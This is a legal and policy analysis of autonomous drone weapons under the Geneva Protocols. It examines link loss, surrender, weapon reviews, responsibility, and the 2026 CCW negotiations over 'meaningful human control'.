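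The attacker's duties continue after the assessment made before launch. Diakonia, a Swedish organization that publishes guidance on this law, points out that attackers must take account of changes on the ground and can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm. The drone that struck in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could update it about such changes. A petrol station may be a military objective if it supplies army vehicles, but nobody can tell from the wreckage whether the one in Zaporizhzhia did. Even if it did, whoever launched the drone had to expect customers there and assess the harm to them entirely before take-off.

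### To whom a change must become apparent

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The preceding clause applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this one does not specify who on the attacking side must act. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in an online legal guide, includes people who carry out attacks among those who must take precautions. A pilot who sees that an attack has become unlawful must therefore break it off, even if a commander has approved it.

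The wording creates a problem when no person is watching. Suppose three children run up to the soldier five seconds before impact, with the link down. If a change becomes apparent only when a person on the attacking side notices it, the duty to cancel never arises. An army could then reduce its duties by monitoring its attacks less. Other parts of Article 57 limit this loophole by requiring attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. The crew may have broken the law if it set the drone to continue without a link in a place where children were likely to appear.

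The children's presence may also be apparent to someone when nobody can cancel the attack. For example, the pilot of a reconnaissance drone may be filming them, or the operator may still be receiving video after jamming has blocked commands to the drone. A court would probably look at the crew's earlier choices here too, especially what they set the drone to do if it lost its link.

The law is less clear when only the drone's software detects the change, for example four people where there was one. Some lawyers argue that the rules on precautions don't require human judgement, so software that detects the children and breaks off the attack could satisfy the clause. The ICRC disagrees, arguing that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, which people can't delegate to a machine.

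Several governments deny that existing law contains a general requirement of human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term and not a requirement of the law of armed conflict. According to a United Nations meeting transcript, Türkiye said that such wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase. Even on these governments' view, an army would struggle to justify software that detected the children and was programmed to continue the attack.

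Armies have long used weapons that they can't call back after firing. An artillery shell can stay in the air for half a minute, and gunners don't break Article 57 if a car they couldn't have expected drives into its path. The comparison with a drone that loses its link for the last 12 seconds of an attack is fair when the gap is that short and the target is in open country. But a drone follows its target into any group he joins, while a shell falls on the place the gunners chose. The comparison also fails for a drone that searches on its own for half an hour.

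### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded or unconscious. The protection ends if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

Attackers must spare such a person if they recognize his condition or if, "in the circumstances", they should recognize it. This wording makes it harder to avoid the rule by not looking. An operator who has clear live video and ignores raised hands breaks the rule, even if he claims not to have noticed them. But if the link failed, an army could argue that this was one of the circumstances, and that nobody could be expected to recognize a condition they couldn't see.

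*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by two American officers who teach law, describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live" that lets Russian soldiers surrender to drones. A soldier arranges his surrender through a hotline, goes to an agreed place and raises both hands to a quadcopter. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed 1.2 million inquiries in the programme's first months, and in November 2022 it posted a video confirming that at least one soldier had surrendered this way. The number of inquiries doesn't show how many others did, and the ministry has an interest in making surrender look easy and safe.

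Lawyers have long disagreed about whether troops on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, since its crew usually can't take them prisoner. During the Iraq war, American Apache helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people could not surrender to aircraft. The two officers reject that blanket rule and think it depends on the situation. They compare the Ukrainian drone's operator to a lone infantryman who goes out to meet prisoners and leads them back. They also quote the US military's own law of war manual, under which troops may not refuse a surrender merely because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient.

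Under one test from the legal literature, a person surrenders if he clearly shows that he no longer intends to fight, the other side can reasonably discern this, and he then submits unconditionally. In their study of the war in Ukraine, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute divide surrender into an attempt, a period of processing and completion. A soldier who raises his hands to an attack drone makes the attempt. If the operator sees him in time to abort, the operator can spare him even though the drone can't take him anywhere.

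The Ukrainian procedure depends on an operator who expects the soldier, watches him and answers. It shows that surrender to a drone can work when it is arranged in advance, but it is much weaker evidence that someone can surrender to a drone already diving at him. If the drone's link to its operator has failed, he gets no answer and can't tell whether anybody has seen him.

Software that called off an attack whenever a person raised his hands would help someone trying to surrender, but soldiers might learn to raise their hands and then run. Anyone who did so would lose the protection of Article 41. Feigning surrender to kill, injure or capture an enemy is a separate violation, called perfidy. Armies that expected such tricks would have a reason to switch the software off.

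Wounds are harder to recognize than raised hands. Suppose one drone injures a soldier while a second is already following him, and he lies still. He may be unconscious, or he may be taking cover with his rifle under him. The second drone stays locked on him in either case. An operator can look for blood, a dropped weapon or an attempt to crawl, and can delay the second attack to get a better view.

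Under Article 40, a party may not conduct hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors, a rule known as the prohibition of "no quarter". The ICRC warns that using autonomous weapons against people could violate it. If the maker's account of the test near Chasiv Yar is right, nobody in the area could have surrendered to those drones. An army could reply that nobody can surrender to a bomb either, and that soldiers were free to give themselves up before the drones arrived. That reply is weaker if the drones keep pursuing individual survivors after the first explosions.

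### Reviewing the weapon before use

A legal review should reveal some of these problems before a drone reaches its crew. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article doesn't set a procedure or require the state to publish the result, so outsiders often can't tell how thorough a review was.

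Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so reviewers have to ask whether crews can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a weapon may fail this test if machine learning changes how it functions after activation, because its users can't predict what it will do. A target lock with fixed software avoids that problem, but reviewers still need to know how often, and in what surroundings, the lock slips off its target.

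A drone could pass review for attacks on vehicles in open country and fail for attacks on people in a town. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. A review that approves the drone without stating those limits therefore gives a crew little guidance.

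Cheap guidance modules make Article 36 reviews harder to organize. A military unit may fit a module to an FPV drone on its own, and the maker may change the software a month later. Article 36 covers adoption as well as development, so a state must review a weapon even if somebody else built it. The article doesn't specify when an update makes a weapon new. An update that lets a drone pick its own targets surely needs a review, while a clearer battery display does not. It is less clear whether retraining the software that recognizes people requires one.

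### Who answers for a wrong death

Suppose an operator marks a soldier, but after the link fails, the lock slips to a passing farmer and the drone kills him. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, "wilfully" attacking civilians is a grave breach, which states must prosecute. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness. So the operator might be guilty if they knew that the lock often slipped in crowds and used it in one anyway, but probably not if they had heard only that it was reliable.

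Commanders are responsible for their own orders. Under Article 86, they can also be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have warned them, and did not take feasible steps to prevent it. This rule is hard to apply to drones because software is not a subordinate. If the operator committed no breach, Article 86 does not make the commander responsible. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision was at fault, for example an order to use the lock in a village despite reports that it slipped there.

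A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 makes a party to the conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. But states at war rarely pay each other's victims, and the farmer's family would struggle to sue a foreign state.

The Protocol binds states and doesn't regulate manufacturers, so the family would have to rely on national law, perhaps by arguing that the lock was defective or that the company hid how often it failed. American courts often protect contractors that built what the government specified.

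Some philosophers conclude that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argues that the programmers can say they warned users that the machine might attack the wrong target, the commander can say that nobody could predict what it would do, and the machine itself can't deserve punishment. He holds that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that leaves nobody in that position.

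The usual view is that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible, because a person can be at fault for choosing to send out a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. The draft text in the UN talks rules out transferring responsibility to machines, as Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) notes with approval. The campaign adds that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control.

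The reply is convincing if the person who launched the drone knew or should have known the risk. It is less convincing if they took every feasible precaution and a rare fault killed the farmer, because convicting them would mean punishing them for bad luck. The law already accepts that some wrongful deaths are not crimes. American investigators found, for example, that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed existing procedures. Autonomous weapons could make such deaths more common, since each person involved may know only part of what the software will do.

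Prosecuting a reckless launch therefore depends largely on proving what people knew beforehand. Little evidence survives the attack, but an army can record who approved it, who chose what the drone would do if it lost contact with its operator, which software version was running, and what tests had shown about that version's errors. Without those records, even a willing prosecutor could be unable to tell a reckless launch from an unlucky one.

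## The dispute over meaningful human control

A prosecutor could learn from good records who approved an attack, but not how much that person should have known or for how long they should have been able to stop it. The best-known name for the missing standard is "meaningful human control", which governments and campaigners have argued about for more than a decade. For drones that follow people, the main disagreement is whether marking a target once gives a person enough control if the drone then finishes the attack alone.

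### From a campaign phrase to two conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. In 2013, when the British government was promising that its weapons would always stay under human control, the group asked what kind of control that would be. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it has some control over the weapon but decides almost nothing. Article 36 called for "meaningful" human control over each attack. Because the word was vague, many governments could accept it, while others objected to it.

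The group has since tried to make the idea more precise. In *Target profiles* (2020), it argued that rules could start from the target profile, because a weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself can't work without one. Operators also need the profile to understand what the weapon will attack. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group supported a definition that included weapons needing "only nominal human input" after activation. Otherwise, an army could escape the rules by having a soldier click "yes" before every strike.

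In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out an influential theory of what the phrase means. They treat the people and the machine as one system and set two conditions. The first, which they call "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting or holding back, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The term does not refer here to software that follows an object in an image. The second is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

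One way to test the first condition is to change the reasons and see whether the attack changes. In the invented case, the operator marks a man 40 seconds before impact, and the link fails for the last 12 seconds. If the man raises his hands 30 seconds before impact, the operator can notice and abort. If he raises them five seconds before impact, a drone set to continue will carry on with the attack, just as it would if he had raised a rifle. The condition therefore fails in the last 12 seconds, even though a person chose the right target earlier.

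A system can meet this condition without a person watching it. If a drone's software reliably recognized surrender and broke off the attack, the drone would respond to the right reason even with no link to an operator. A drone without such software would fail the condition, even with a perfect link, if its operator was occupied with nine other drones and missed the surrender.

To meet the tracing condition, only one person needs to understand the system well enough. A pilot who learned to use the target lock in half an hour and has heard only that it is reliable doesn't, but an engineer who knows how often the lock slips in crowds might. The attack could then count as traceable even though the pilot didn't know the lock might slip.

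Artillery is an awkward case for the theory. A shell in flight doesn't respond to reasons, yet few people would say that gunners have no control over their guns. Supporters can answer that control comes in degrees, and that a shell, unlike a drone, doesn't follow anyone. But the theory sets no limit on how long a weapon may fly without responding to reasons. A twelve-second flight and a two-minute flight both fail its test, so an army that wants to allow one and forbid the other needs another rule.

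### Control over effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers rules of that kind. Its delegate told the UN talks in Geneva that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, which was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It would also ban those that target people, and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

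The argument for the ban on targeting people is that a soldier, unlike a tank, can stop being a lawful target within a second. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its August 2026 working paper also covers risks outside war. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

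The ICRC's proposed wording would forbid autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The ban would clearly cover a drone sent to search a field for soldiers. It would not cover the drone in the invented case, because the ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous if it only locks on to a target that a person has already defined. If the lock shifts to someone else after the link fails, the drone attacks a person no human chose. The ban is meant to prevent this, but its wording may not cover the drone.

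Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would add any that humans can't meaningfully control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) worries that control over the use of force "risks being downplayed" as the talks concentrate on compliance with the law. The worry has some basis, because an attack on a surrendering man can be lawful if nobody could feasibly have known he had surrendered. A rule about control would require the army to explain why it chose a weapon that left nobody able to know.

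Stop Killer Robots considers a user's "functional understanding" of the weapon a key part of control. By that standard, the operator in the invented case could lack control from the moment they marked the target, long before the link fails, if nobody had explained when the lock tends to slip. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control, whichever term the states prefer.

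Campaigners find it harder to say where control becomes too weak. A homing missile also finishes its flight with no one able to respond to a surrender. A strict reading of "meaningful" would prohibit weapons that armies have used for decades, while a loose one would permit the drone in the hypothetical case.

### Judgment and command

The United States avoids the word "control". Its Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this phrase when it revised the directive in 2023, but may drop it after the new review the White House has ordered.

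American officials argued in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks that having control over a weapon is different from exercising judgment about its use. An operator who approves every recommendation by reflex has control but exercises hardly any judgment, while a commander who studies the area, picks a suitable weapon and limits where it can go may exercise a great deal without touching the controls. How much human involvement is appropriate also depends on the situation. When missiles are approaching a ship, a requirement to approve each interception could get the crew killed. Singapore made a similar point in Geneva about air defence, saying that a person could hardly intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds.

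The attack in the hypothetical case looks acceptable under the American standard if it happens on open ground, because a person examined the man and chose him shortly before impact. The same attack might not be acceptable in a market, even if the gap in the link were no longer. The directive gives no figure that separates the two cases, and the army that wants to attack decides what level of human judgment is appropriate.

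In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts object that armies have already lowered the standard for human control through their own practice. For decades, states have used air-defence systems with automated functions and treated brief supervision by an operator as sufficient, even when the operator lacked the knowledge or time to question the computer. By the time diplomats began to discuss human control, this diminished role had become normal, so "appropriate" control could mean just the usual practice.

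If they are right, drones could repeat the process. When armies send thousands of drones to fly the last 300 m alone, and describe every attack as human-controlled, a 12-second gap becomes normal. When better software allows a one-minute gap, it will look like a small step. Their argument is easier to illustrate than to prove, however. The Pentagon's own advisers severely criticised the Patriot's 2003 mistakes, so at least some insiders didn't accept that level of supervision. It is also hard to show that habits in air defence influenced the people who now design and buy drones.

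Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command". The best argument for the change is that armies have never controlled each act of violence from above. Commanders tell soldiers what to achieve and what to avoid, train them, and answer for the result. A soldier responsible for a dozen robots can't steer them all but could still command them in this sense. Britain's delegation in Geneva made a related argument when it warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. It described control as something armed forces exercise by governing both people and equipment.

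In the invented case, the test would be whether a commander who understood the lock had allowed its use on open ground and forbidden it in villages. The last 12 seconds would matter much less. But human subordinates understand the purpose of an order, and a soldier who finds a man with his hands up can see that the order no longer applies. A drone with a simple target lock can't do this, so its commander has to foresee what a soldier could have noticed on the spot.

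### Ukraine's argument from jamming

Jamming gives Ukraine a reason to oppose any rule that requires a drone to keep a working link to its operator until impact. An army that followed such a rule would lose drones and have to send more crews close to the front, giving an advantage to any enemy that broke it. Ukraine is also fighting for its survival against a larger country, so its soldiers have little patience with rules that seem to favour the invader.

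In *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, University of Edinburgh professor Andrew Hoskins said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. Everybody is satisfied when operators agree with the machine and are right, but he thinks nothing changes when they correctly overrule it.

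That last claim goes too far for drones, since an operator who rightly overrules one may save a life. But commanders may never hear about a farmer saved this way, and they will certainly hear about a tank that got away, so operators have a reason to let attacks continue.

Jamming is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has marked, but it is a less convincing argument for letting drones search for targets by themselves. Where no signal gets through, drones may have to search without approval, but an army can still send a drone whose pilot marks a target before the link fails. A country's survival is a weaker argument than jamming because it has no natural limit. Any government can say that it is fighting for its existence, and the law of armed conflict binds attacker and defender alike. People in Zaporizhzhia have also been attacked by a drone with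 no link.

Ukraine hasn't used these arguments to reject all rules. Its defence ministry still banned fully autonomous targeting in August 2026, although the country had no official policy on autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media. In the 2026 negotiations, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or could accept one, LB.ua reported, citing *The Guardian*.

### Is marking a target once enough?

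Diplomats argued over this question almost directly in the summer of 2026, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The experts were trying to define a lethal autonomous weapon system. Their draft excluded a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or specific group of targets".

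Israel defended the exception. Its delegate said on 1 September that once a person has determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Israel considered the exact moment of the strike much less important than who had chosen the target.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, gives a legal reason for drawing the line there. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding how the law applies to the target, and confirming that this particular person or object is the one to attack. An operator who picks the target can complete all four before the weapon sets off. When a weapon searches by itself, the fourth task must wait until it finds something,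 and only the machine is there to do it. A mobile rocket launcher is a lawful target, but somebody or something still has to check that the vehicle in view is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

Ireland called the exception a loophole. On 31 August, its delegate argued that the operator's assessment of the target "degrades over time" as a weapon operates for longer and travels further, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. Brazil had suggested that the exception should apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack. Germany thought Brazil's condition might answer the concern that excluding "fire-and-forget" weapons would make the definition too narrow.

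A judgment that was sound at the start of a flight becomes less reliable the longer the flight lasts. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 5% chance of a change that would make the attack wrong, such as a surrender or the arrival of civilians. The chance of such a change is about 1% during the last 12 seconds of the invented case, but it would be about 79% if the drone followed the man for half an hour without a link. The 5% is also invented, but the chance would grow with the length of the flight at any constant rate.

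The delegates found it hard to turn this into a rule. Singapore objected that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, because an operator can't control the weather or the enemy's behaviour. It suggested requiring people only to take "the anticipated circumstances" into account, and South Korea agreed. China pointed out that since the First World War armies have used weapons that the victim sets off, so their users never know the moment of the explosion. If the exception required users to determine that moment, the definition would include many weapons that nobody considers autonomous.

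Ireland also raised the problem of time in the part of the text on human control. It proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". The drone in the invented case would fail this test for 12 seconds. Singapore replied that the wording implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy.

Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on the length of the flight, the terrain and the reliability of the lock, which neither side wanted in the definition. If the flight is short, the ground is open and the lock rarely slips, the operator's decision is still fairly up to date when the drone strikes, and few commanders would demand more of a missile. If the targeted man can reach a crowd before impact, or the software might follow somebody else, the attack may no longer be the one the operator approved. Sari's reasoning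 leads to a similar conclusion. When a lock slips, the drone has a new target that nobody has verified, and he lists three things a weapon can do when a legal question arises after launch: return control to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack. Without a link, the drone can't return control, and current software can't judge a surrender or weigh civilian harm, so the drone would have to break off.

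### Which drones the draft definition covers

A few hours before the experts adopted their report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how to read the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system meets it depends on what the system "is capable of", regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The experts had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. The chair also confirmed the exception for specific targets, but did not say how long a person's choice of target stays valid.

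A drone that can only follow the man its operator marked therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if it flies the last 12 seconds or the last ten minutes without the operator. Norway's delegate interpreted the exception similarly, saying that it covers one highly individualized target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular number plate, or a group that belongs together in space and time, such as a convoy on a certain road. In Norway's view, the definition would apply to the weapon if the operator named three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield.

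Drones with more capable software are harder to classify. Suppose a drone can search for people by itself, but on this flight its operator marks one. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the definition includes this drone, but the exception suggests otherwise. The United States classifies a weapon by how people use it. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), an American statement to the Geneva talks, gives the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and pick tanks.

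It is also unclear whether a drone selects a target when it loses sight of a person and finds him again, which is called re-acquisition. The software's makers can say they designed it to find the same man, but on the chair's reading their purpose doesn't settle the question. One state could argue that such a drone is capable of selecting a target, and another that the operator had already determined the target.

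| Drone | Definition, on the chair's reading | American classification |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the marked man and breaks off if it loses him | outside | semi-autonomous |
| Follows the marked man and searches for him again after losing him | arguable | semi-autonomous, if meant to strike only him |
| Can search by itself, but the operator marks a man this time | arguable | semi-autonomous in this use |
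| Searches an area for people or vehicles that match a profile | inside | autonomous |

States also disagreed over whether the text should say "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Under the first wording, an operator could identify a formation of eight soldiers and let the drone decide which of them to attack. Bangladesh wanted the second, so that a person would have to identify each of the eight. Panama and Colombia also preferred it and said the ICRC had proposed it. The chair kept the first wording and gave "a particular formation" as his example. If a medic is walking with the eight soldiers, the choice of wording could determine whether anyone looks at her before the drone attacks.

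Drones outside the definition remain subject to the ordinary law of armed conflict. Drones inside it aren't automatically illegal, as several delegations said in September 2025 when they asked for a broad definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. New Zealand said in 2026 that the exception should not free any weapon from safeguards that would otherwise apply. But if a future treaty requires tests and limits only for weapons inside the definition, the manufacturer of a simple lock-and-continue drone could ignore them.

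### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though it is officially dated 4 September. The chair presented it a week later and said that 30 days of formal meetings over three years had produced a definition, a statement that the law of armed conflict applies, and a requirement of "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, the report also lists measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life and to assign responsibility. It is not binding, and it leaves open what kind of instrument might follow.

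Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the experts did not choose the term "meaningful human control". Israel preferred the order "control and human judgment" because it thought the older phrase could be read as a demand for continuous human supervision. It argued that designers and planners can also exercise judgment when they set a weapon's limits before launch. Bangladesh feared that indirect control would make human involvement merely "remote or procedural". The programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

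The report's concrete measures concern the kind of limits a crew can set before launch. The ICRC noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration and required only that users be able to impose such limits. It considered this a bare minimum that states must not treat as optional. Canada disagreed and said the measures were not cumulative obligations. In the invented case, the ICRC's position would require that the crew be able to restrict the drone's flight, while Canada's would let the crew decide that restrictions are unnecessary.

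Some provisions were removed during drafting. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring weapons they can't use lawfully. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September 2026 that he had removed a paragraph because "shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing.

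The text was cut further on the last night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, the ICRC had listed requirements like these last four among the elements that states must keep. A reliability requirement would have given reviewers of a target lock a reason to ask how often it ends up on the wrong person. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Reviewers could use that requirement to ask the same question, but with less force.

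### The vote and the review conference

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC cited that number in a statement quoted by Anews. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without promising to accept a binding treaty.

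The decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating a binding instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or 55% of its 128 parties. By November, more than 95 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots. But the convention works by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that all the others support.

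Several military powers objected. Russia had said at a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. Its delegate agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and Washington had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Israel also opposed binding commitments. Türkiye had said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis of a binding treaty or require anyone to share source code or training data.

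These positions are reasonable in one respect, since a treaty written now might fix rules around today's technology and could put states that obeyed it at a disadvantage against those that didn't. But the same states also develop and sell the weapons, and WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that leading developers want fewer restrictions. States also disagree about what existing law requires in the last seconds of an attack when the drone has no link to its operator, which weakens the argument that existing law is enough.

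Russia also slowed the conference with procedural objections, which forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Early on 21 November, after a night of negotiation, the parties agreed on a compromise. The group of experts will continue through 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

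Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating a treaty at once. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues. The compromise goes a little further than that, because the experts now have to produce an instrument, but any party can still prevent that instrument from becoming binding.

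Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as willing states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible venue if consensus failed, Anews reports. A majority could finish such a treaty without Russian or American consent and might write stricter rules on human control, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they joined. The negotiators would also have to decide again whether to exempt a drone that loses contact with its operator after the operator marks the target.
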